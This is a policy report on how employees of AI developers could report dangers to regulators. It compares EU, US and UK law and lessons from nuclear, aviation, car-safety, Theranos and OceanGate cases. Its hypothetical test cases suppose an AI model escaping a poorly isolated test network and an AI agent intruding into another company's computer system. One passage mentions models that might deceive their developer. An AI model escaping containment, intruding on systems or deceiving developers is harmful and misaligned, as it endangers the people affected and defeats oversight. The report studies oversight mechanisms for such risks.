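AIWI suggests that an American employee might qualify for SEC protection if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders. She would have to report separately to the SEC. An employee reporting a danger could instead write to California's Attorney General, if SB 53 covers her, and to the AI Office. She would be protected if the company punished her for writing to the Attorney General, but perhaps not if it could prove that it punished her only for writing to the AI Office.

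In the Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This wording covers dangers as well as breaches and is not limited to staff in Europe. But an employee cannot sue a company for failing to follow it, so the tool's anonymity is the main protection for someone in San Francisco. She would be safer leaving out trade secrets and any detail that only a few colleagues could know.

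### The United Kingdom protects danger reports

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, as amended, protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, sexual harassment, damage to the environment, or an attempt to conceal any of these. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law, and it can be in another country. An evaluator at Google DeepMind in London could therefore report a dangerous test in California.

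The Act requires that the danger has happened, is happening or is likely. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. The evaluator in Case A could find this standard difficult to meet, since most tests on poorly isolated networks probably harm nobody. She would answer that she has to show only that someone's safety is likely to be endangered, not that anyone is likely to be hurt.

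If an employer dismisses a worker for making a protected disclosure, an employment tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit. An agreement not to make such disclosures has no legal effect.

A UK worker must meet different conditions depending on whom she tells. A reasonable belief is enough if she tells her employer. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a body that ministers have designated to receive workers' reports on particular subjects, but she must then reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit. The conditions for telling anyone else, such as a journalist, are stricter.

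### Prescribed persons and the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, the British government's team for testing advanced models, is not on the government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, as updated on 26 November 2025. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is not on the list either. The employees in the three test cases would have to look for a listed body whose remit happens to cover their concerns.

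| | Closest prescribed persons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: poorly isolated test | Health and Safety Executive or local council | Showing that the test could endanger people's health or safety |
| Case B: false claim about an evaluation | Business secretary for company misconduct; Serious Fraud Office for serious fraud | These bodies deal with the deception, not the model |
| Case C: intrusion hidden from the victim | Information Commissioner, if the agent reached personal data | No listed body covers computer intrusions in general |

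The remit of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, suits Case A well because it includes risks to the public from "the activities of persons at work". The US workplace safety agency, by contrast, mainly protects a company's own employees. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors need to show only a possibility of danger.

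An inspector can also ban an activity immediately, without going to court, if they believe it will risk serious personal injury. In theory, a British inspector could stop the evaluator's test before it began, which neither the AI Office nor any of the US agencies could easily do. But local councils enforce safety law in most offices, and their inspectors are used to checking fire hazards and machinery. To stop the test, one of them would have to accept, perhaps within a day, that a model escaping from a computer network could physically injure someone.

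The AI Security Institute has people who could judge that, but no statute allows it to demand records, enter a laboratory or stop a test. It examines models with their developers' agreement. An employee who takes a concern straight to the institute must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures. According to the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, one way to meet them is to have already told the employer substantially the same thing, as the evaluator in Case A has done. She would also have to convince a tribunal that going to the institute was reasonable in the circumstances. This should be easier than defending a disclosure to a newspaper, but she might not succeed.

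Ministers could remove this uncertainty by adding the institute to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Bodies on the list usually oversee or regulate their sector, as the older *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance* explains, but the institute does neither. Developers might also give the institute less access to their models if staff took their complaints there. Employees would still benefit considerably, because they could put a technical question to a specialist without first working out whether the law protected them.

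## How do nuclear, aviation and car-safety regulators handle technical concerns?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses each safety concern it receives and writes back to the person who raised it. In aviation, pilots and mechanics can report mistakes and near-accidents to NASA, which removes their names before passing the information on. The car-safety regulator can pay a whistleblower a share of the penalties it collects. All three systems cover private companies as well as listed ones. They depend on a steady supply of minor incidents, which AI also has, but also on licences, inspectors and engineering standards, which AI regulation mostly lacks.

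### How the NRC handles an allegation

The NRC licenses the country's commercial reactors and many other users of radioactive material. It calls a safety concern about them an "allegation". *Management of Allegations* (2024), the manual NRC staff must follow, defines this as an unverified assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the agency regulates. An engineer who thinks a backup pump is too weak can therefore report it without naming a rule the plant is breaking. The manual sets no minimum level of seriousness for an allegation.

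Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, in person, by phone, by email or on paper. Staff also treat claims they notice in newspapers or on social media as allegations. They do not accept information off the record, because the agency has to act on what it learns. Whoever receives the allegation should send it within five days to an allegation coordinator, who gives it a number and tracks it until it is closed.

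The coordinator and the recipient's supervisor first look for an "overriding safety issue", which requires an immediate response. If they find one, managers can contact the plant at once and hold the formal meeting afterwards. The evaluator in Case A, who thinks her company is about to run a cyber test on a poorly isolated network, would need a response this fast. By contrast, the EU's AI Office gives itself 14 working days to say whether it has authority over a report.

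For less urgent concerns, an allegation review board normally meets within 30 days. A senior manager chairs it, and the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office attend. If someone alleges deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and a lawyer should join them. The board judges how much each concern matters to safety, decides who will examine it and sets an expected completion date. If a technical concern is still open after six months, the board generally meets again and then reconvenes about every four months.

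The board can send inspectors, ask specialists elsewhere in the agency for a technical review, or request information from the company. Technical staff can also interview the person who reported the concern, and the NRC may pay her travel costs. Her concern therefore reaches people who already understand reactors, whereas an SEC lawyer would need someone to explain an AI evaluation.

The NRC tries to keep the identity of a worker who reports a concern from her employer. It neither confirms nor denies to the company that a particular person made a report, and inspectors normally write up their findings without mentioning that an allegation prompted the inspection. According to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, even the inspectors who examine an allegation would not know who made it. The NRC's 2024 manual is less strict and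 lets managers give the name to inspectors who need it for their work.

NRC staff must also tell a person who reports a concern when the agency may reveal her name. It may do so to deal with an overriding safety issue, obey a court order, inform Congress or investigate wrongdoing. If she says her employer retaliated against her, the agency will name her to the employer, because it could not investigate otherwise. Someone who is still reluctant can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, though this has exceptions too.

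If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knows who raised the concerns, it sends that person a letter within about 30 days restating them, so they can correct any misunderstanding early in the review. During a long case, the agency should update the person at least every 180 days. A closing letter then explains how staff examined each concern and what they concluded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is not required to give whistleblowers such an explanation.

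The NRC includes less detail in its closing letter if the concern involves security. When a report suggests a weakness that many sites might share, the NRC restates the concern but gives no details of its evaluation or conclusion. An agency that received reports about the theft of AI model weights would probably need a similar rule, and some employees would never find out whether they had been right.

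### When the NRC asks the company

The NRC's practice of asking the company to examine the allegation is the most contested part of the process. The manual gives the sensible reason that the company is responsible for running the plant safely and its staff can reach the equipment and records immediately. But the company may have caused the problem or ignored an earlier warning about it.

In March 2007 a former security manager told the NRC that guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. The NRC referred the matter to the plant's operator, Exelon, which reported that it could not substantiate the claim. That September a television station gave the agency a video that one of the guards had filmed of his colleagues asleep. A panel of senior NRC officials reviewed how the agency handled such allegations, and the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) lists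 the panel's recommendations among the sources of its changes.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought an earlier set of revisions did not go far enough. In a 2009 letter to the NRC, POGO objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response" and said it wanted the agency to refer as few as possible.

The current manual keeps the preference but adds safeguards. Staff should still request information from the company "whenever possible and appropriate". Unless there is an overriding safety issue, they generally should not do so if:

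- the request would reveal who made the report, and that person objects;
- the company could use what it learned to compromise an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request;
- the information came from another government agency that does not want the company to have it.

The company has to explain who did its review, how independent they were and how they chose interviewees. NRC staff should then check part of the answer themselves, for example by looking up the documents it cites or doing their own inspection.

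These checks work well for a corroded pipe, which will still be corroded when an inspector arrives, but less well for conditions that managers can change beforehand, such as a guard sleeping on duty or, at an AI company, the settings of a test network. In Case A the managers have already rejected the evaluator's concern, so asking them again would add little unless someone independent examined the network.

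Some of the NRC's own specialists have also found it hard to get the agency to act. In 2016 seven of its electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens about a design weakness that could leave a reactor's emergency equipment without usable power. A failure at the Byron plant in Illinois had exposed the weakness four years earlier. The engineers wanted the NRC to order operators to fix the problem promptly or shut down their reactors, but the agency let the reactors keep running while the operators installed protection under an industry programme.

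### What the allegation figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. This is about five a week, few enough for a board to discuss each one. The SEC receives around 100 times as many tips.

NRC staff substantiated 18% of reactor allegations in 2024, down from 26% in 2023. For other users of radioactive material, the figure fell from 56% to 39%, though some of the 2024 cases were still open. These percentages don't measure how many reports were accurate. Under NRC rules, staff do not substantiate a concern if the facts are true but reveal no safety problem or violation. They can also close a concern if they have too little information to reach a conclusion.

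Retaliation was the most common subject. By the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation claims it received in 2024, although it was still working on most of those that merited investigation. The NRC offers mediation before it investigates. It made 18 offers in 2024, and both sides agreed in eight cases. An employee who wants reinstatement or back pay must complain separately to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and mediation does not extend that deadline.

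The NRC also looks for patterns in the number of reports from each site. At the St Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from workers and anonymous sources rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Many were about people being afraid to raise concerns. During a routine inspection in June 2024, a team interviewed 12 people from four departments outside operations and found that they felt free to speak. A safety culture specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in operations. The team found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors.

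The routine inspection alone would have made the plant look better than it was. The agency could tell from the increase in allegations where to look, but not what was wrong. Inspectors found no new problems with the safety culture when they returned in March 2025. Allegations fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which also counts reports from people outside the plant.

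The NRC updates these site-by-site figures every month. It also lists the substantiated allegations that led it to take regulatory action, such as citing a violation or issuing an order, though one action may address several allegations. California, by contrast, will publish only anonymised annual totals of the reports it receives about AI. There is good reason for caution, because an employer could use detailed figures to work out who had complained. This is easier at small companies, so the NRC withholds figures for most of them.

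The NRC's handling of technical concerns depends on unusually thorough supervision. The agency stations inspectors at every operating plant, and even the best-performing of the 95 reactors each receive thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A reactor's licence contains detailed technical limits, such as how long it may run while a backup generator is out of service, so an inspector can often check a worker's claim against a numerical limit. The agency can also change, suspend or revoke the licence. It took 71 escalated, or more serious, enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

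### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, that airline quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines heard nothing. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, identifies the airline as United and says it did report the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know what to do with the information.

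The FAA set up a reporting programme in April 1975 and soon decided that NASA should run it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who admitted a mistake to the FAA would be giving it evidence against herself, whereas NASA cannot punish her. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* (1996, since replaced by newer versions) explains that NASA's involvement would protect people's anonymity and so produce more reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

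Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), people can report "actual or potential" deficiencies in aviation safety, so they don't have to wait for something to go wrong. Each report goes to an analyst who knows the field. NASA employs active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics for this work, and does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline.

The 1996 circular describes how NASA made reports anonymous. The paper form had a strip for the reporter's contact details, which an analyst could use to ask questions. NASA then stamped the strip with the date, tore it off and posted it back without keeping a copy. Staff also deleted anything in the text that might identify someone, normally within 72 hours. They replace airport names with "ZZZ", and NASA (2021) lists companies among the identities it removes.

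In return for reporting, pilots receive two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything it learns from the report, to take action against them. If it discovers the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
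- the FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within 10 days.

The 10 days run from when the pilot knew or should have known about the problem, according to Martin, a lawyer who advises AOPA's members. Officials can interpret the other conditions strictly. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but ruled that his conduct was not inadvertent either.

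A pilot who waits past the time limit to see whether anyone notices her mistake loses the protection. The leniency that White House task force officials have proposed for AI companies may not include a time limit.

NASA does not promise confidentiality to people who report crimes or accidents. It sends those reports to the authorities with the names on them. A similar exclusion might apply to an employee in Case C, whose company has hidden an AI agent's intrusion into someone else's computer system, if the intrusion was a crime.

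According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. NASA has sent more than 8,150 hazard alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports are useful mainly in combination, because together they show which mistakes people keep making. NASA says the system contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

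The ASRS has two weaknesses as a model for employees of AI developers. NASA can alert the FAA or an airport to a hazard but cannot order anyone to fix it. NASA also removes companies' names from the reports, which makes them much more useful for identifying a confusing approach to an airport than for identifying an airline that ignores its engineers. If the evaluator in Case A used such a system, other developers might learn from her description of the network, but her own company could still run the test as planned.

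Immunity from the regulator's penalties would not help an AI researcher much. It matters to pilots because the regulator can take away their licences, but AI researchers have no licence and fear their employer instead.

### Complaints to the FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

An aviation employee who wants the regulator to act against her company can complain directly to the FAA, which can inspect the company, fine it or suspend its certificates. The FAA needs to know which company and aircraft she means, and it will often need to speak to her. Federal law protects her from retaliation if she reports a violation of aviation safety rules. The FAA examines the safety problem, while the Department of Labor investigates any retaliation complaint, which she must file within 90 days. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would adopt the same short deadline.

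The FAA has far more technical authority than any AI regulator, since it must approve the design of a new type of airliner before the manufacturer can sell it. But it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who did this work there, but they acted on the FAA's behalf and had a duty to tell the agency about safety problems.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty readings activated it and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

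People at Boeing had seen signs of danger years earlier. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A House transportation committee investigation published in September 2020 found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator test but did not tell the agency.

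The FAA missed this concern because it had delegated the work to people whose careers depended on Boeing. It learned of other concerns but discounted them. For example, several FAA specialists worried that debris from a failed engine could cut the cable that controls the 737 MAX's rudder. FAA managers overruled them after Boeing argued that a redesign would be impractical.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had the expertise and legal power to act, but it chose to remind pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

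In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's leaders, and he later contacted federal agencies. He told Congress that the agencies had shown little interest. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the software's design, not on factory errors, so his warning did not predict them. But the agencies could not have known this without examining what he told them.

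In December 2020 Congress explicitly extended the retaliation protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. It also gave the FAA more control over whom manufacturers appoint to represent the agency, and banned supervisors from interfering with these representatives' work.

AI regulation leaves even more of the technical judgement to companies than the FAA did. California, for example, lets large developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. Their employees have no formal duty to inform the state comparable to the one Boeing's representatives had to inform the FAA. The external auditors companies have promised under the White House accord will face the same conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them.

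### Kim Gwang-ho and the Hyundai engines

In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engines, according to Claims Journal (2021). Kim flew to Washington with an internal report from Hyundai's quality control team, Posky writes in *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million* (2021). His lawyers said his evidence showed that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a flaw that made engines seize and catch fire, according to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021).

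Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and do not need a licence to sell it. But a carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, even if the defect breaches no particular standard. Because of this duty, Kim could report a violation without finding a rule about how to build an engine. He had evidence that Hyundai knew about a dangerous engine and had not done enough.

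NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and Kia had been too slow to recall over 1.6 million vehicles, and in November 2020 both companies agreed to settle. Published figures for the penalties vary because they include different parts of the settlement:

| What the figure includes | Total for both companies |
|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million |
| Cash and required spending on safety improvements | $137 million |
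| All of the above, and penalties due only if the companies broke the agreement | up to $210 million |

The first figure comes from NHTSA, the second from Krisher's *Whistleblower gets $24M in Hyundai-Kia engine recall case*, and the third from Kim's law firm, Constantine Cannon (2021).

In November 2021 NHTSA made its first whistleblower award, paying Kim $24.3 million. This was 30% of the cash penalties, the highest share the law allows. Congress had created the programme in 2015. Like the SEC's, it pays awards of 10% to 30% when the penalties exceed $1 million. NHTSA did not finalise its detailed rules until December 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

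Kim waited more than four years for the settlement and another year for his money. Hyundai had dismissed him in November 2016, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. NHTSA says the law protects whistleblowers' confidentiality and protects them from retaliation, which they can report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. But an American retaliation law may be little help to someone who works in Seoul for a Korean company. A large award can make up for years without a salary, but only the few people whose reports lead to large penalties receive one.

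Kim's case depended on a recall duty, but no US law specifically requires an AI developer to withdraw a model because it has a dangerous defect. The fines for AI developers are also too small to support whistleblower awards like NHTSA's, which are paid only when penalties exceed $1 million. A single fine under California's SB 53 cannot exceed that amount.

### What AI regulation has and lacks

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Cars | Frontier AI in the US |
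|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Required for each reactor | Required for aircraft designs, airlines and pilots | Not required for new models | Not required |
| Inspectors | Permanently at every operating plant | FAA staff, but manufacturers' employees do much of the checking | NHTSA investigates suspected defects | Federal specialists test models only by agreement |
| Engineering standards | Detailed limits in each licence | Detailed rules for design, maintenance and flight | Federal standards and a duty to recall defective vehicles | Voluntary practices and companies' own frameworks |
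| Minor incidents | Plants record equipment faults | Over 10,000 reports in a typical month | Owners' complaints and warranty claims | Incidents that companies disclose or outsiders discover |

The lack of licences is probably the least serious gap, since NHTSA dealt with Hyundai without one, but it does make urgent action harder. The FAA can ground an aircraft by withdrawing its approval, but a US agency that agreed with the evaluator in Case A would usually have to persuade her company or a court to act, unless it could use export controls.

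Inspectors are harder to do without. The EU comes closest to having them for AI, but the AI Office's evaluation unit is very small by nuclear industry standards.

The missing standards affect some AI complaints much more than others. Specialists disagree about how to tell whether a model would deceive its developer or help a novice make a weapon, so an inspector could not settle a dispute about either by measurement. But whether a test network has a live internet connection is an ordinary computer security question, and an inspector could compare the network with the federal practices of October 2026 in an afternoon. Resolving Case A therefore depends more on an inspector's right to enter the building than on advances in AI safety science.

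Judging by the accounts they published in 2026, AI developers already have enough minor incidents to learn from, but they lack a neutral body like NASA to collect such reports directly from employees. Anonymity would also be harder to guarantee than in aviation. NASA can conceal which of thousands of pilots filed a report by changing an airport's name to ZZZ, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a model's escape from an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the team.

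## What happened when insiders at other private companies went to regulators?

Theranos and OceanGate were both private companies whose claims about new technology were hard for outsiders to check. A former employee of Theranos, a blood-testing company, emailed a federal office that could inspect laboratories and stop their work. Inspectors arrived three days later, and their agency imposed sanctions within ten months. A manager dismissed from OceanGate, which built the submersible Titan, complained to an office that dealt only with the dismissal. No agency examined the danger the manager had reported, and the Titan later imploded with five people aboard.

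### Theranos: two complaints, 18 months apart

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in California in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors came to value it at about $9 billion. But a former senior employee said that in December 2014 the company was routinely using its own machine, Edison, for only 15 tests, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*.

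Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee whose grandfather sat on the company's board, objected to how it handled proficiency testing. In this testing, an outside body sends samples to a laboratory and compares its results with those of other laboratories. The laboratory must treat the samples as it treats patients' blood. Shultz believed that Theranos was reporting results from ordinary commercial machines and leaving out the different results from its own Edison machines.

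In 2014 Shultz emailed the New York State officials who ran one such programme, without giving his real name (Longreads, 2016). An official replied that the practice he described would be a form of cheating and would break state and federal rules. She didn't need to know whether Edison worked, because Shultz had asked about a rule, not the technology. But New York could not close a laboratory in California, and it announced no action against Theranos. Shultz also complained to Holmes, and resigned that April.

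Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, left the same month. On 19 September 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Early press reports did not name her. Weiss, writing for Entrepreneur, describes a complaint to CMS alleging that managers had told staff to keep using the technology in 2013 and 2014, even though it could give "radically different results" within a day.

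CMS inspectors arrived on 22 September. The next day, Theranos (2015) wrote a letter, apparently for them, in response to a request for a list of the machines it was using for each test.

Cheung's email was probably only one reason for the visit. CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey", and laboratories like this one need a routine inspection about every two years. In her email, Cheung told the inspectors what to look for, which was valuable at a company that insiders accused of hiding the laboratory where it kept its own devices.

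### What the inspectors found

The inspectors finished their on-site work on 20 November. In January 2016, CMS told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients and gave it 10 days to respond, Fortune (2016) reported. Groden's (2016) *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* reports that, over six months, 81 patients received results from blood tests without adequate quality control. G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny* lists more routine failures, such as poor calibration, freezers at the wrong temperature and procedures that the laboratory director had not signed.

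An experienced inspector could recognise these breaches without deciding whether Edison was a sound invention. The breaches also differed somewhat from what the insiders had alleged. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on claims that it had cheated in proficiency testing, told staff to keep testing patients despite problems, or deleted quality-control data. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and an agency can leave an allegation out of its findings without rejecting it. Still, inspectors who can enter a company's premises and read its records may find serious problems even if they cannot confirm every allegation. In May 2016 Theranos withdrew all Edison results from 2014 and 2015.

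CMS inspected quickly but acted more slowly, sending the January letter nine weeks after the on-site visit. In March it proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate, fine the company $10,000 a day, stop its Medicare payments and ban its owners from running laboratories for two years, according to Dark Daily (2016). CMS imposed the sanctions on 7 July, according to The Dark Report (2016). Theranos closed its laboratories in October. In a later settlement, Theranos agreed not to own or operate a laboratory for two years, and CMS dropped the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

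The SEC brought its fraud case in March 2018. It accused Theranos, Holmes and the former president, Ramesh Balwani, of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating the technology, the company's revenue and its work with the US military. Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, while Balwani contested them.

| | CMS | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| What it had to show | The laboratory broke testing standards | The company and its managers deceived investors |
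| Time from Cheung's email to formal action | Under ten months | Two and a half years |
| What it could stop | Tests on patients' blood | Further deception of investors |
| Outcome | Theranos paid $30,000 and agreed to stay out of laboratory work for two years | Holmes paid $500,000, gave up control of Theranos and accepted a ten-year ban on running a listed company |

The SEC case came 17 months after the laboratories closed, so it could not protect their patients. The ban on Holmes would not have stopped her from running another private company. Criminal prosecutors also charged her with defrauding patients, but in January 2022 a jury acquitted her on those charges and convicted her only of defrauding investors. Another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

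### OceanGate: a safety report becomes a dismissal case

OceanGate, based in Everett, Washington, planned to take paying customers nearly 4,000 metres down to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible, Titan, had a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium end sections, an unusual design for such depths. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, began inspecting Titan in December 2017, before the engineers handed it over to his team.

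The timeline below draws on the *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), by the U.S. Coast Guard panel that investigated the accident. It also uses Lochridge's emails with the workplace safety agency OSHA, which the Coast Guard published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2018 | Lochridge submits a report on 26 items that need correction or further attention |
| 19 January | He argues for more tests of the hull at a two-hour meeting with the chief executive, Stockton Rush |
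| 23 January | OceanGate fires him, according to the Board; his own email to OSHA gives 19 January |
| 6 February | He complains to OSHA |
| 26 February | OSHA emails the Coast Guard about the complaint |
| 7 March | OSHA tells Lochridge that the Coast Guard knows about it |
| 16 March | OSHA staff discuss a lawsuit by OceanGate against him, which the Board dates to 25 June |
| 12 December | Rush dives alone in Titan to 3,939 metres |
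| 13 December | Lochridge withdraws his complaint |
| 2019 | OceanGate retires the damaged hull that Lochridge inspected |
| 2021 | OceanGate takes a replacement hull to the Titanic |
| 18 June 2023 | The replacement hull implodes, killing Rush and four others |

Lochridge attached his inspection report to his first email to OSHA and explained that the manufacturer had certified Titan's viewport for only 1,000 metres. By the end of February he had told OSHA that the company's head of human resources, who had resigned over safety, and three industry experts were willing to talk.

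But OSHA's investigator first had to find a retaliation law that covered Lochridge. The closest was the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who raise maritime safety concerns, so on 23 February the investigator asked him to explain whether he counted as a seaman. Nobody at OSHA was responsible for assessing the viewport.

OSHA collected evidence from both sides but never began the investigation. The investigator told the Board he had a significant backlog. After eight months, 11 cases were still ahead of Lochridge's, according to Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented* (2024).

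Another employee fared better under the same law. ISHN's *Seaman fired for cooperating with investigation into his brother’s death* (2019) reports that OSHA found a barge company had retaliated against an employee who helped a Coast Guard investigation. The Coast Guard was already involved in that case, whereas Lochridge was relying on OSHA to involve the Coast Guard.

### The referral that never arrived

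The Coast Guard regulates vessel safety, so it was the right agency to tell about Titan. OSHA's investigator emailed a Coast Guard employee who had previously monitored such complaints alongside other duties. After the accident, forensic specialists found that the employee had never received the message. The employee had received other OSHA emails sent before and after it, and had forwarded them to a successor. The Board does not explain why this one did not arrive.

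OSHA seems not to have noticed that the Coast Guard hadn't replied. OSHA's assurance of 7 March gave Lochridge reason to think that the responsible agency had his complaint. He later confirmed to the Board that he had never contacted the Coast Guard directly about the hull. He may have had other reasons for not doing so, but he could not have known that the referral had failed.

The message might have achieved little even if it had arrived. The published file contains an OSHA email of the same date, apparently the same message, which enclosed a retaliation complaint "for your information". The email did not mention the viewport or ask anyone to check the vessel, and it did not list Lochridge's inspection report by name among its attachments. A busy official could easily have filed it as an employment dispute.

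The Coast Guard had another chance in August 2019, when OSHA sent it two lists of cases under the seamen's law. One showed the OceanGate case as open and the other as settled. The Coast Guard took no action, and by then its best opportunity had passed. Titan had been in Everett, within the Coast Guard's reach, until at least 9 April 2018, six weeks after the lost email. OceanGate then took it to the Bahamas, and its later dives to the Titanic were in international waters. A Coast Guard reservist testified that Rush had told him he planned to operate there to avoid the agency's authority.

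The Board blamed the disaster mainly on OceanGate's poor engineering and testing, and on a workplace where people feared dismissal if they spoke up. But it also called the lack of a timely OSHA investigation, combined with poor communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard, a "missed opportunity" for the government to intervene. It recommended that the two agencies formally agree on how to share evidence, investigate together and proceed when the Coast Guard has to intervene during an open OSHA case. It also wanted the Coast Guard to hire specialists to help local inspectors with novel vessels.

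The agencies have already changed some of their procedures. OSHA now sends all complaints under the seamen's law to a shared Coast Guard inbox that duty staff monitor full-time, and the Coast Guard has rules for tracking them.

This fixes the most obvious fault, the unreliable inbox, but the sender should also describe the danger separately from the employment dispute, include the technical evidence and check that someone at the other agency has agreed to assess it. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act could create a similar problem. An employee of an AI developer could take a retaliation complaint to the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, and her evidence might never reach a specialist.

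### Could the complaint have prevented the disaster?

Lochridge testified in 2024 that OSHA might have prevented the tragedy if it had looked into his concerns, according to Fortune (2024). The Board wrote, slightly more cautiously, that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic expeditions.

An OSHA ruling in Lochridge's favour could have given him his job back but could not have banned a dive. The Coast Guard had more relevant powers but lacked expertise in submersibles, and its guidance on them dated from 1993. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducted a parallel investigation, and its report, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), also lists insufficient voluntary guidance and US regulations among the safety problems.

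Lochridge had also inspected a different hull from the one that failed. One of his main concerns in his email to OSHA was the viewport, but the Board concluded that the implosion probably began either at a glued joint or in the carbon fibre near the front of the second hull. Lochridge had also told OSHA that he had asked whether OceanGate had tried everything to get the hull and its glued joints tested. A specialist who followed up his questions in 2018 would have been looking at the right parts of the design, and OceanGate might have had to test the replacement hull more thoroughly. It made only 11 test dives with that hull, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking it to the Titanic.

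### What two cases can suggest

These two cases cannot show how often regulators respond well or how often insiders are right. They are famous because one company collapsed and five people died in the other's vessel. Journalists would rarely cover a mistaken complaint about a safe laboratory, or a correct one that an inspector quickly resolved. The nuclear regulator's records of hundreds of allegations a year are much better evidence of both rates. Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. In early 2018, an official would have seen a dispute between a dismissed manager and a chief executive who was willing to dive in the vessel himself.

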